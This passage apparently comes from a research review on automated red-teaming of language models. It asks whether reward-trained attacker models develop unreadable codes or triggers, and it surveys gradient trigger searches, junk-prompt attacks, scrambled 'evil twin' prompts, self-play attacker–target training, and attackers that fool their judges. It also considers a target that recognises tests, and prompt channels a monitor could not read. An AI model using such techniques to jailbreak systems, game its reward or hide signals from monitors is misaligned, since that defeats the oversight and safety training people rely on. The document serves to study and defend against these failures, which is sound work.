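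Experiments with neural networks are consistent with this. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues had networks bargain using two kinds of message, one with a meaning fixed by the game and one made of symbols that had no meaning at the start. Networks rewarded only for their own gains could negotiate fairly with the meaningful messages but failed to make effective use of the meaningless ones, which networks rewarded for their joint gains did learn to use. A survey, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), explains that a receiver has reason to stop paying attention to a sender that communicates only for its own benefit. An attacker and its target share fewer interests than bargainers do, so an attacker should find it even harder to establish new meanings. It can still exploit meanings the target already knows, most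 of which are expressed in ordinary English.

These arguments apply to codes but not to triggers. They assume that a message affects the receiver only by informing it, and that the receiver can then choose whichever response earns it the most reward. But a language model may react to a string because of a quirk in its weights, and keep doing so until training removes the quirk, even if this lowers its reward.

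Liu and colleagues prove that the target would have no such quirk at equilibrium. If some prompt still drew a harmful reply, an attacker that always sent that prompt would keep the target at the lowest possible score. The target could then do better by refusing everything, so this could not be an equilibrium. The theorem counts a reply as harmful if the judge labels it so, and Liu and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee that training reaches the equilibrium. The sampling barrier is one reason it might not, because the target learns to resist the attacks it receives. A trigger that the attacker never samples can therefore stay in the target, where an outsider using gradient search might find it.

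### Where both sides might gain from a code

Real training differs from pure conflict in several ways, and even a little common interest can support a coarse code. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* describes a game with three states. In the first two, the receiver prefers a different act for each state. The preferred act is worth 10 to the receiver and 2 to the sender, while a compromise act is worth 8 to the receiver and 10 to the sender in either state. The sender therefore uses the same signal for both states, and the receiver, unable to tell them apart, chooses the compromise. The two agree about the third state, so the sender can reveal it fully.

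Shared weights are one possible source of common interest. When the same model plays both roles, what it learns about a phrase while writing attacks may carry over to how it reads the phrase as the target. This would make a code easier to form, but the two roles would still need an incentive to use it. Liu and colleagues reward each role separately, and found it critical to also normalise the two sets of rewards separately so that one model could learn from opposite signals. If developers instead trained the model on the sum of both rewards, the opposed terms would cancel and only the remaining terms could shape its behaviour. The idea that shared weights would produce a code is conjecture in either case.

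Some of those remaining terms reward both sides. Liu and colleagues reward each role for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format. Each role can earn this reward whatever the other writes, so it gives them no reason to communicate. A shared reward encourages a code only if one side can earn more of it by understanding the other. The attacker's bonus for keeping a request in its original category comes closer to meeting that condition, because it rewards the attacker for leaving harmful requests recognisable, and the target can use that. But the bonus depends on an outside classifier being able to read the request's meaning, so it discourages a private code.

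Using different judges to reward the attacker and the target could be riskier. Some replies might score well with both judges, and a code for requesting those replies would then increase both models' rewards. This is also conjecture. Liu et al. and Bullwinkel et al. avoid the problem, at least for harmful replies, by giving both sides the same score with opposite signs.

The target may also benefit from any cue that a prompt comes from the attacker, because Bullwinkel and colleagues reward it both for resisting the attacker on harmful goals and for being helpful with ordinary requests from a separate dataset. If the attacker's prompts share some quirk of style, the target can refuse everything with that quirk without learning what makes a request harmful. People reading the prompts might not notice the quirk, in which case it would be an unreadable channel, though one that makes the target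 refuse.

The attacker loses if it gives itself away, so its reward should discourage any quirk that the target could recognise. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues also reward the attacker for well-formed prompts that follow the prescribed strategy, and it can earn that reward even when the attack fails. The target's reward directly gives it an incentive to recognise a test, but it is conjecture that it would use a cue people cannot read. One symptom of such recognition would be a target that resists the attacker it trained against but fails against other attackers making similar requests.

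Finally, the target may adapt slowly. The case against codes depends on where learning would eventually settle, and Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues warn in *Some dynamics of signaling games* against assuming that learners get there. When developers update the two models in turn, the target is frozen while the attacker trains, so a trigger that works at the start of the attacker's turn keeps working until that turn ends.

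In *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015) simulated populations of senders and receivers in thousands of random games with three states, three signals and three acts. The share of runs in which communication evolved rose steadily with the degree of common interest, but communication still survived in about 2% of the runs in which the two sides ranked the acts in exactly opposite orders. Most of these runs cycled. Receivers learned to use the signals against the senders, the senders changed their signals to exploit the receivers' new habits, and the receivers adapted again. None of the runs was settling into an equilibrium. In one game, the receivers' acts carried between 0.67 and 0.69 bits of information about the state throughout the cycle, out of a possible 1.58.

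There are reasons to be cautious about this. When Martínez and Godfrey-Smith added random mutation to the simulation, communication disappeared from all of the fully opposed games. An attacker's sampling likewise keeps introducing new variants. Opposite rankings are also a weaker form of conflict than payoffs with a constant total. In an earlier paper, *Communication and Common Interest* (2013), Godfrey-Smith and Martínez found a few games with opposite rankings in which informative signals were stable, but they make no such claim for games with a constant total. However, Martínez and Godfrey-Smith cite Elliott Wagner, who found chaotic signalling even in constant-total games.

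Simulations with simple strategies give some evidence that slow learning can keep signals informative between opponents. It is conjecture that this also happens between language models. If it did, the code would keep changing, and a monitor might work out its meaning only after the attacker had stopped using it. Developers could look for such a code by sending the same prompt to copies of the target saved throughout training. A short-lived code would work on a few neighbouring copies and fail on those saved well before or after them.

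## Unreadable prompts that language models respond to

The argument that attackers will drift into unreadable channels depends on targets responding to text people cannot read. Researchers have been finding such text since 2019, mostly by searching directly for strings that produce a chosen output. Most of these searches use the target's gradients or output probabilities, so they show which strings a target responds to but not whether a trained attacker would ever write them.

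### Universal triggers

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short strings that would push a model towards a chosen output whatever text they were added to. If *t* is an ordinary input, *a* the added string and *y* the chosen output, the search tries to minimise

E[L(*y*, f(*a*; *t*))],

where f is the model, L is large when the model is unlikely to give the output *y*, and E averages over many inputs. The search starts with a filler such as a repeated "the" and keeps swapping in tokens that should lower this average, according to the gradient.

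Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A nonsensical string of six tokens led the smallest version of GPT-2, an early text generator, to write explicitly racist statements in 63% of 100 samples. One of the tokens named an ethnic group, but that token alone had this effect in only 2% of samples.

Some triggers turned out to have simple explanations. In one task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Adding "nobody" to the start of the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. Wallace, Feng and colleagues traced this to the training data using pointwise mutual information:

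PMI(word, label) = log[*p*(word, label) / (*p*(word) · *p*(label))].

Suppose a word occurs in 1% of examples and a third of all examples are contradictions. If the two were independent, about 0.33% of examples would have both. If 0.9% do, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the natural log of 0.9/0.33, or about 1. "Nobody" had a higher PMI with contradiction than any other word, so a monitor who knew the training data could have predicted its effect, but the GPT-2 trigger had no such explanation.

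### Gibberish learned from a reward

*RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is closer to training an attacker. It trained a small network inside a frozen language model to write prompts of two or five tokens. Another frozen model used each prompt for a harmless task, such as classifying reviews or rewriting negative sentences as positive ones, and the network was rewarded according to how well that model did. Across seven classification datasets, the five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy, compared with 68.6% for prompts written by people.

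Many of the best prompts in Deng and colleagues' experiment were gibberish, such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either", which was used for rewriting sentences. When they restricted the network to fluent prompts, the average perplexity fell from about 254,000 to 82, but the score for preserving the content of the original sentences also fell, from 72.1 to 52.4.

However, the conditions for finding gibberish were unusually good. The prompts were very short and the reward gave credit for partial success, so the network had far less to discover than in the earlier example with the 20-token trigger. The models were also versions of RoBERTa and GPT-2, which had not learned to follow instructions. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues note in *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) that machine-made prompts have lost much of their appeal as substitutes for handwritten ones because newer models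 respond better to natural language. Gibberish may therefore have less of an advantage over plain requests today.

### Scrambled text that keeps its meaning

Some unreadable prompts are distorted versions of readable ones. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed and McCabe, 2023) found that many ordinary prompts have an unintelligible "evil twin" that gets similar behaviour from a model. In one example, which Rakotonirina and colleagues cite, several models were more likely to explain how stars form when given "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect" than when asked in English.

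Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for such strings systematically. Given a natural sentence *S*, they looked for a string *x* that maximises

Σ log P_M(*S* | *x*, *t*),

where the sum runs over the search models M and over several instructions *t*, such as an instruction to translate *x* into natural language. Each search began with the words of *S* in random order and some exclamation marks.

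They then gave models the resulting text along with a question in ordinary English. One set of questions was about invented entities, so the models could not have already known the answers. The other set was 100 easy arithmetic problems. As a control, they used the shuffled words and exclamation marks that the search had started from. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Models | Facts: natural | Facts: shuffled | Facts: after search | Arithmetic: natural | Arithmetic: shuffled | Arithmetic: after search |
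|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two models used in the search | 93% | 48% | 90% | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Five other models, on average | 98% | 54% | 80% | 88% | 27% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, one of those five | 98% | 61% | 88% | 95% | 25% | 53% |

The search made the scrambled text much more useful, even to models that weren't used in the search. But much of the information came from words in the original natural sentence. Duan and colleagues removed one token at a time and measured the change in the model's final internal representation. The tokens with the largest effects were mostly words from that sentence. When they barred the search from using those words, performance dropped considerably.

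Most of these strings would work poorly as unreadable channels, because a monitor with a capable outside model would often recover their content, as GPT-4o did for 88% of the factual questions. Without such a model, a monitor who reads only English might give up on them.

Training can also improve a model's ability to read scrambled text. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned four models on scrambled arithmetic problems, which raised their average accuracy on new scrambled problems to 31.8%, compared with 20.6% after training on the natural versions. A co-trained target could similarly become more sensitive to such text, but only if its own reward favoured understanding it.

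Rakotonirina and colleagues searched automatically for ten-token prompts that made the language model Pythia produce an exact continuation, without starting from natural sentences. They analysed 208 prompts that worked. They could shorten 73.2% of these without changing the continuation, and prompts lost 2.6 tokens on average. The last token was nearly always essential, and it usually led into the continuation as it would in ordinary text.

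The researchers next replaced each remaining token with 10,000 common alternatives. Some tokens were fillers, which the prompt needed but which hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace. Others were keywords with only a few substitutes, often related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". The tokens that the researchers judged important had a median of 2 working substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest. So people could partly explain the prompts, but they had already seen the continuations, which a monitor trying to predict the target's response would not have.

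### Prompts made entirely of junk

Many attacks add a meaningless string to a harmful request that anyone can read. In *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (2026), Rando and Vaiter removed the request. They wanted to know how hard it is to find a string of junk that makes a model begin a particular harmful reply with no instruction at all. If the opening of that reply consists of the tokens *y*_1 to *y*_m, they minimised

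F(*x*) = −Σ log *p*(*y*_i | *x*, *y*_1, …, *y*_(i−1)).

The deliberately simple method began with 100 meaningless tokens, tried random replacements at one position after another, and kept those that lowered F. Rando and Vaiter allowed 100,000 evaluations for each of 50 harmful replies. They counted a search as successful if a judge gave at least one of the resulting replies full marks for both harmfulness and coherence.

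| Target | Successful searches | Average evaluations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 52% | 49,182 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 62% | 33,536 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% | 38,229 |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 18,272 |

Junk that produces a chosen harmful reply therefore exists for all four models, and changing one token at a time is often enough to find it. This supports the idea that an attacker could reach a trigger through small improvements. But the score used here gives much more guidance than an attacker usually gets. When F falls from 50 to 20, the probability of the chosen opening rises from about 2 × 10⁻²² to 2 × 10⁻⁹. The search can build on that large improvement, while an attacker with only sampled replies would almost certainly not detect it.

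Meaningful text also made the search easier. Rando and Vaiter compare their results with an earlier attack that used a similar random search but kept the harmful request in the prompt, along with a carefully written template. The earlier attack succeeded on every request in the same dataset with far fewer evaluations, and its meaningless part was typically about 20 tokens long instead of 100. An attacker that starts with readable requests would have little reason to replace them with entirely meaningless text.

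The junk was easy to tell from natural conversations of similar length because its perplexity was far higher under all four models, with clear separation between the two distributions. Rando and Vaiter therefore regard their method as a way to diagnose faults, not a realistic threat. They tested only models of about 7 billion parameters, and the search needed access to the models' probabilities.

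### How often random strings have an effect

In some target models, strings that merely disrupt the model are much more common than strings that produce a chosen reply. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often nearly random prompts cause a runaway reply of at least 20,000 tokens. They generated each 40-token prompt by mapping random numbers to the vocabulary of a small language model.

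For rare failures, they kept the tenth of the prompts with the longest replies, generated variations on them and repeated the process. If this takes *m* levels, including the initial sample, the estimate is

*p* = 0.1^(*m*−1) · (share of the last sample that reaches the threshold).

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the process took four levels, and 33.5% of the last sample reached the threshold. The estimate is therefore 0.001 × 0.335, or about 3 prompts in 10,000.

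In *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with prompts that looked more like English. They replaced the random mapping with a diffusion language model, which turns random noise into text. The table shows the estimated share of prompts that caused runaway replies in some of the models.

| Target | Nearly random tokens | Text closer to English |
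|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 46.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 11.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.6% | at most 0.001% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 0.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.03% | 0.37% |

These rates don't apply to ordinary use, since users don't write random tokens. In the original experiment, changing the model that supplied the vocabulary altered some estimates by up to a hundredfold. A runaway reply is also a much less specific effect than obeying a harmful instruction. Still, the results show that some recent models respond badly to a large share of meaningless strings. They also show that unreadability does not always cause the failure, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed about eleven times as often on the text closer to English.

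Al-Lawati and colleagues also tested how well perplexity distinguishes the successful prompts from real ones. They calculated it per character, because a tokenizer may split one rare character into several tokens, most of which are easy to predict after the first. Real user prompts had a perplexity of 1.9, successful prompts made of nearly random tokens had about 38,000, and successful prompts closer to English had 3.6. A filter set to flag 1% of real prompts caught all 805 of the nearly random prompts but only 67.9% of the 293 closer to English.

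Some of the prompts that passed the filter did not make sense. The diffusion model's successful prompts included made-up product names and unfinished sentences, and one mentioned taking money to "the Pitavumium". A reader would find such a prompt odd but would have little reason to expect a 20,000-token reply, so it could still serve as an unreadable channel.

### What transfer between models implies

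The evidence on whether unreadable prompts transfer between models is mixed. The trigger for the smallest GPT-2 model produced explicit racism in 58% of samples from a GPT-2 model three times its size. According to *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023), the same string also works on OPT-350M, which is from a different model family. Deng and colleagues found that their gibberish transferred between RoBERTa and GPT-2. Prompts often did as well or better when moved from a small model to a larger one, but did much worse when moved from a large model to a small one.

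*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested 20-token triggers on 13 open chat models and measured how much each trigger changed the share of harmful requests a model answered. Some triggers transferred to models that had learned to refuse by imitating example replies. But triggers optimised on such models had, on average, no effect on Llama 2 Chat 7B, Gemma 7B and a Starling model, which had also been trained on preferences between replies. Triggers optimised on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model did not work reliably on the 13-billion-parameter one, or vice versa.

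Rando and Vaiter nevertheless found junk prompts for models including Llama 2 Chat 7B. They searched for a separate 100-token string for each harmful reply, whereas Meade and colleagues wanted one short string that would work for many requests. A model can therefore have many narrow weaknesses without having a broad one that is easy to find.

If a string works on many models, it is probably because their training had something in common. The word "Nobody" fooled several models trained on the same dataset, and the scrambled problems of Duan and colleagues contained words that every model had learned. Rakotonirina and colleagues cite earlier work in which the machine-made prompts that transferred best contained more English words and depended less on word order. Readable cues can transfer too. *Model Hypnosis* (2026) reports that optimised choices of animal names, and some choices of phrasing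 and formatting, usually pushed other models in the same direction, especially models from the same family.

If a string works on only one model, it probably exploits a quirk of that model. Neither result is evidence of a convention between attacker and target, because the target was not trained during these searches.

When Wallace, Feng and colleagues searched for triggers with two copies of a question-answering model instead of one, most of the triggers they found worked better on other models. An attacker that trains against a varied population of targets, as GPT-Red does, should similarly favour weaknesses that the targets share. Developers could then study its strange prompts on other models, which they couldn't do if the prompts exploited a quirk of one target.

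## What trained attackers have written

Researchers who search directly for unreadable triggers often find them, but attackers trained by reward since 2022 have mostly written ordinary English, which grew more repetitive as training went on. Some have written broken English, and some nonsense that fooled the judge.

### The first trained attackers

Perez and colleagues used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, as the attacker. The target was the same model with instructions to behave as a chatbot, and the judge was a smaller version that they had fine-tuned to recognise offensive remarks. Before any training, the attacker wrote half a million questions, of which 3.7% drew an offensive reply. They then trained it to imitate the questions that had worked, and went on to reinforcement learning with the reward

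R = −log(1 − *r*),

where *r* is the judge's probability that the reply is offensive. A probability of 0.5 earns 0.69, and a probability of 0.99 earns 4.6. Any prompt without a question mark earned −3 whatever the reply, so this reward did depend on the prompt, though only on one character of it.

They also tried a KL penalty at three strengths. With the strongest penalty, the attacker's questions were about as varied and provocative as those written by paid human testers. With the weakest, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" This is mode collapse, but the questions are still readable. They probably work because they invite the chatbot to imagine what it could get away with.

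The penalty was there to prevent this kind of collapse, but collapse onto a readable question costs little. Suppose that one question in a thousand contained "invisible" before reinforcement learning. Raising that share to 78% requires a KL divergence of at least

0.78 · log(0.78/0.001) + 0.22 · log(0.22/0.999) ≈ 4.9 nats.

If 78% of the attacker's outputs had instead been the 20-token trigger from the earlier example, which has a log-probability of −200, the divergence would have been about 155 nats. A penalty too weak to prevent the actual change could still prevent this one.

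At most 19% of the questions from attackers trained with reinforcement learning were offensive, compared with 36% of the human testers' questions. A monitor that flagged only offensive prompts would therefore have missed most of the attacks, even though they were readable.

In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) got rougher text from a much smaller attacker. They trained GPT-2 Large to write prompts that made GPT-2 XL, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, produce toxic text. The reward combined the judge's confidence that the reply was toxic with a bonus for prompts that differed from each other in the target's internal representations. It did not include a score for the quality of the prompts' English.

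A separate toxicity classifier marked 31% of the replies to these attacks as toxic, compared with less than 1% of the text that GPT-2 XL wrote unprompted. The prompts named sensitive subjects, such as women, gay people and the police, in broken English that kept restarting or repeating itself. A reader could still see the subject and expect an unpleasant continuation. Casper and colleagues could not say whether the repetition helped the attacks or was a by-product of training. Retrying the prompts without the repeated words would help to settle this.

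Without the diversity bonus, the attacker ended up writing prompts made almost entirely of the words "would" and "you". GPT-2 XL mostly repeated the words back, and none of its replies were toxic. This is structural drift without a channel, because the prompts failed to produce the behaviour the judge was supposed to reward. One possible explanation for this odd result is that the reward was a continuous confidence score, which can rise slightly while every reply remains far from toxic.

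In a second experiment, the same kind of attacker tried to make a version of GPT-3 state falsehoods. Without the diversity bonus, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were the same string, which consisted of a few repeated politicians' names followed by part of a headline. The bonus greatly changed what the attackers wrote, although it rewarded them for variety and not for making sense.

### Nonsense that fooled the judge

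An unreadable prompt can earn a high reward without exposing any weakness in the target. Let *h* be the share of replies that really are harmful, *s* the share of those that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless replies that it wrongly marks as harmful. If the judge gives one point for each reply that it marks, the attacker's average reward is

E[R] = *h* · *s* + (1 − *h*) · *f*.

If a judge flags 80% of harmful replies (*s* = 0.8) and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones (*f* = 0.05), an attacker that draws harmful replies half the time gets an average reward of 0.43. If some odd kind of text raises *f* to 0.95, an attacker that uses it gets 0.95 without ever drawing a harmful reply, so training would favour the odd text.

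Casper and colleagues saw this happen in the GPT-3 experiment, where they trained attackers with three judges. They trained the first judge on 20,000 of the target's statements, which they paid people to label as true, false or neither by common knowledge. They trained the second on CREAK, an existing collection of true and false claims, and the third on the same 20,000 statements labeled by ChatGPT. Each percentage in the table comes from the judge in that row.

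| Source of the judge's labels | Ordinary statements marked false | Replies to attacks marked false | What the attacker wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 74% | Repetitive fragments about American politics |
| CREAK | 61% | 95% | Abuse and descriptions of violence |
| ChatGPT | 17% | 76% | Abuse, or strings of programming vocabulary |

All three attackers succeeded according to their own judges, but the one with the highest score had failed at the task. Most of the replies that the CREAK judge marked as false made no claim, and they were not especially likely to be untrue. The judge trained on human labels did not rate the examples that fooled the CREAK and ChatGPT judges as false. The human labels included "neither", which made it harder to earn a reward with text that makes no claim.

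GPT-3 continued the strange strings of programming vocabulary with more strange text, as a text generator normally does, and the judge judged the result incorrectly. The strings resemble triggers, but a trigger makes the target misbehave. Retraining the target to resist such prompts would waste effort because the error is in the judge. Developers can distinguish a real trigger from a judge error by reading the replies or giving them to a different judge.

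Developers have recently tried to block some of these routes in advance. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the target's reward to zero if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request are non-Latin, so that it can't evade the judge by switching to another script. This guards against drift in the target's text, which gets less attention than drift in the attacker's.

Judge errors also inflate reported success. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, an attacker that makes 512 attempts at a goal has an over 99% chance (1 − 0.99^512) of at least one apparent success. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, had a person check replies that a judge had marked as harmful. They found that automated judges could overstate success rates by up to 213%, or more than three times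 the true figure.

### Self-play and surprising text

The attackers of 2022 and 2023 trained against frozen targets, which could not have learned a code. In Self-RedTeam, the self-play system of Liu and colleagues, the attacker and the target both learn, so they could at least in principle develop one. Two things hold the attacker's text close to natural language: a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 and a bonus for keeping a rewritten request in its original category.

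Liu and colleagues compared this attacker with one they trained against a frozen target. The frozen-target attacker's attacks became much less varied, and GPT-4o classified 86.3% of them under just one of 35 known tactics. This attacker tended to turn any request into one about a disinformation or social media campaign, and the share of its rewrites that stayed faithful to the original category fell to about 60%. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the attacks. Self-play alone did not keep the attacks varied, however, since a version without private reasoning before each move produced the least varied attacks of all.

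The self-play attacks were also harder for the original model to predict. Their perplexity was 24.74, compared with 8.62 for the attacks written against the frozen target, which means the original model gave each token an average probability (a geometric mean) of about 4% and 12% respectively. Drift would raise perplexity, but so would greater variety, because one stock phrase is easier to predict than many different ones. The tactic counts make variety the more likely explanation. Real gibberish also has far higher perplexity. The best unrestricted prompts that Deng and colleagues found reached 254,000, although they measured it with a different model.

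Neither perplexity figure can rule out a hidden code. The healthier attacker had the higher perplexity, even though higher perplexity suggests less readable text. A developer who stopped training whenever perplexity rose would have kept the other attacker, which wrote about disinformation campaigns.

### Narrowing despite a reward for coherence

AdvGRPO, from Bullwinkel and colleagues, constrains its attacker more than most systems do. It uses a KL penalty and a second judge that scores each prompt, partly for coherence. The judge's score drops to zero if formatting such as headings or code blocks suggests that the attacker has started answering the harmful request instead of asking for it.

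An attacker based on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, trained to succeed with a single message against GPT-4.1, drew harmful replies to 79.1% of held-out requests. It also succeeded 77.5%, 71.6% and 69.1% of the time against three smaller models from other companies that it had never trained against. Since most of the effect carried over, the attacks cannot have relied mainly on quirks of GPT-4.1.

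The trained attackers still collapsed onto a narrow set of framings. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that keep the attacker's choice of each next token more random. One helped slightly but was hard to tune. The other kept the token choices random but left the dominant strategy in place, which makes sense because an attacker can change nearly every word of a story and still use a story every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies instead. A reward for coherence doesn't address the problem, because an attacker can repeat the same framing many times without becoming less coherent.

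When Bullwinkel and colleagues co-trained a smaller Qwen target with an attacker of the same size, the target became much more resistant to attacks from outside the training loop. The attack success rate fell from 23.7% to 1.7% on one collection of harmful requests. It fell only from 39.3% to 24.0% on a collection of jailbreaks that tell the chatbot to adopt an unrestricted persona, which they think may be because the training attacks were too narrow. If the target had only learned to recognise a private signal in its training attacker's prompts, it should not have improved so much on attacks without that signal.

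In 2025, Wen and colleagues introduced RL-Hammer, the prompt-injection attacker that earns partial credit from several targets. They trained it without a KL penalty, so its training did less to keep it close to the original model. A published example of its attacks is still in readable English. One example is weak evidence about the rest of its output, but it shows that an attacker can remain readable without a KL penalty.

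### How one pattern takes over

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) gives the most detailed record of an attacker losing diversity. Tava set out to reproduce the collapse that Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported. The attacker was again a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. The reward was 1 if a classifier judged the target's reply harmful and 0 otherwise. The prompt itself was not scored, and the KL penalty was weak. In each of three runs, the attacker was updated 24 times and the target 12 times.

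To measure diversity, Tava used a sentence encoder, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content lie close together. For each goal *b*, let *d*_b be the average distance between the attacks written for it. The share of diversity that the attacker has kept is

ADR = Σ *d*_b(after training) / Σ *d*_b(before training),

where ADR stands for attack diversity retention and the sums run over the goals. In the first run, the average distance fell from 0.221 to 0.143, so the attacker kept about 0.64 of its diversity. On fresh samples at the end, the three runs scored 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Meanwhile, success on the first attempt rose from between 0% and 4% to between 58% and 85%.

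Diversity did not fall steadily. In one run it was 1.66 times its starting value after two updates, and in another it stayed above its starting value for eight updates. Part of the later fall came from the attacks getting longer, because longer texts tend to score as more similar on this measure. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the three runs had kept 71%, 68% and 72% of their diversity.

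The kinds of attack that succeeded also changed. An automatic labeller matched each successful attack to the closest of seven descriptions. Requests framed as fiction or as a hypothetical case rose from 14.4% of successes in the first three updates to 63.2% in the last three. Obfuscation, which covers encodings, misspellings, euphemisms and requests split into pieces, fell from 0.6% to 0.1%. A drift into unreadable text might have shown up as a rise in this category.

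However, nobody checked the labels by hand, and gibberish would also have received the label of the closest description, unless it was far from all seven. At most 2.9% of the attacks in any sample taken during training were invalid, but valid attacks were not necessarily readable. Tava counted an attack as valid if it had at least 20 and fewer than 1,500 characters and did not open with a stock refusal, so a hundred characters of word fragments would pass. Outsiders cannot read the attacks because they remain private.

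#### The causes of narrowing

In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) investigated why this happens. Tava compared the same co-training with two variants, one that kept the target frozen and one that halved the attacker's learning rate, and ran each once.

| | Co-trained target | Frozen target | Half learning rate, co-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
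| Diversity kept after 12 updates | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Diversity kept after 24 updates | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Attacks with the commonest opening, updates 21–24 | 83–88% | 80–92% | 62–77% |
| Success of attacks with that opening, updates 19–24 | 62% | 60% | 33% |
| Success of other attacks, updates 19–24 | 52% | 47% | 23% |
| Success against the target in training, updates 21–24 | 57–65% | 51–67% | 25–35% |
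| Success against the untrained target, after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker's range of attacks also narrowed when the target was frozen, so changes in the target cannot be the main cause. Co-training delayed the narrowing but hardly reduced it by the end. This delay may help explain why Liu and colleagues found that self-play kept attacks varied, since we would have drawn the same conclusion here if training had stopped after 12 updates. Their system also differed in its reward, learning method and use of one model as both attacker and target.

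Tava traces the narrowing to how the reward is turned into weights. The attacker writes 16 attacks for each goal. If only one succeeds, the average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so that attack gets a weight of +3.9 and each failure gets −0.26. If eight succeed, each success gets only +1. Rare early successes therefore have a large effect on the attacker. In the three earlier runs, goals with a single success supplied 45% to 66% of all the positive weight over the first three updates and less than 8% over the last three.

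A small advantage is then enough for one pattern to spread. In the co-trained run, attacks with the most common four-word opening succeeded 35% of the time over updates 7 to 12, compared with 21% for other attacks. If each new round of attacks reproduced the mix of the previous round's successes, the odds of an attack using that opening would grow by a factor of 0.35/0.21, or 1.67, every round. Its share of all attacks would rise from 10% to 85% in about eight rounds. With the real attacker, the rise took somewhat longer, from 7–16% around updates 7 to 11 to more than 83% by update 21.

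This calculation doesn't depend on what the opening means, so a meaningless fragment with the same advantage would spread as fast if the attacker wrote it often enough to begin with. In these runs the attacker began with ordinary language, and the patterns that spread were ones it could already write. Attacks that resembled earlier successes also did better by 13 to 14 percentage points over updates 2 to 12, whether or not the target was learning, so training favored attacks close to what had worked.

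The wording after the opening stayed varied. Tava measured variety by how few three-word sequences attacks on the same goal shared, and the score stayed within 4% of its starting value throughout. Because the attacker was not repeating itself word for word, a check for duplicate text would have missed much of the narrowing.

The record also shows how misleading a raw KL figure can be. The update estimated the divergence from the reference model with the quantity

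e^δ − δ − 1, where δ = log(π_ref/π)

for each token. In the run with a frozen target, the average briefly reached 2,562, which sounds like a complete departure from English. If this was an average over tokens, one token in a hundred could have produced it, provided that the attacker had cut that token's probability to about 1/256,000 of its value under the reference model. The opposite change, in which the attacker made the token 256,000 times more likely, would have added only about 0.11 to the average. A spike on this measure can mean that the attacker has stopped writing something ordinary, while new and strange words may barely register. In the half-rate run the estimate never rose above 1.2 in the first 19 updates, and the attacks narrowed anyway.

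### An attacker that started with gibberish

All of these attackers began as models that wrote fairly normal English, so they may have stayed readable only because they rarely sampled anything else. Limbach and colleagues instead used a diffusion language model as the attacker, which fills in masked words across a whole text rather than writing from left to right. It had learned from raw text, not conversation, and at the start many of its prompts were empty or gibberish, with a long tail of very high perplexity.

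In each training cycle, the attacker wrote many prompts, a judge scored the target's replies, and the update made the prompts with the best replies more likely relative to those with the worst. The training also kept the attacker close to a frozen copy of its starting model, but that model had written the gibberish, so staying close to it did little to favour good English. The reward did not favour good English either, because it did not score the prompts.

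The highest-ranked prompts were typically coherent, and the rejected ones were often empty or gibberish. In one set of experiments, empty prompts disappeared during training, and the attacker's prompts came to cover a wider range of meanings with a narrower range of words. By the sixth cycle, the attacker had also largely stopped writing prompts that made the target reply incoherently.

In this case, the reward favoured readable text. The attacker could produce gibberish from the start, but gibberish lost out because it usually drew poor replies. This is evidence against the idea that unreadable prompts have a general advantage because developers have trained targets to refuse readable ones. It is weaker evidence about triggers, which are a tiny fraction of all gibberish. Random samples would seldom include a good one, so a few strings could work very well even though most nonsense fails.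 Limbach and colleagues also based their description on perplexity and on looking at the prompts, and did not test whether people could predict the replies.

When Limbach and colleagues raised the learning rate far enough, the variety of words collapsed at every strength of the anchoring penalty they tried.

### Evidence on a negotiated code

Most of these studies measured success and diversity and did not look for codes, so the lack of reported codes is weak evidence that there were none.

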